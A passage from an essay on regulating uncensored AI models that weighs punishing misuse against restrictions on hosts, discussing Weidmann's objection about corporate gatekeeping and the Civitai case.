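The alternative is to leave the models alone and punish people who do harm with them. Fraud, hacking and making bombs are crimes whichever tool a person uses. This approach doesn't restrict novelists or security testers, and nobody has to decide in advance which models are too dangerous. It is probably the best option for small uncensored models, which add little to what is already available.

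It is much weaker where a single crime could do enormous damage. Punishment comes too late for the victims, and it can't deter someone who expects to die, as at least two of the attackers who used chatbots in 2025 did. It should deter fraudsters better, since they want to be free to spend the money, but many work from countries where the victim's police can't arrest them. Offences such as possessing a manual let the police act sooner, but only if they learn what is on somebody's computer.

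Weidmann's objection applies to the proposals that go beyond this. He argues that a few companies already decide what everyone else may ask a machine, and a duty on hosts would give one more company the same power. For Hugging Face, that company will soon be Nvidia, which also sells most of the chips that AI runs on. The Civitai case supports his worry, because the pressure came from payment companies, which don't answer to voters or to the people whose files disappeared.

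That is a reason to prefer a published law with a right of appeal over private pressure, even though Weidmann would object to both. A narrow rule, limited to the most capable models and the most serious kinds of harm, would leave the companies less to decide. His argument is also less persuasive for the largest models, because an uncensored copy doesn't give ordinary people much power if they can't afford the hardware to run it.
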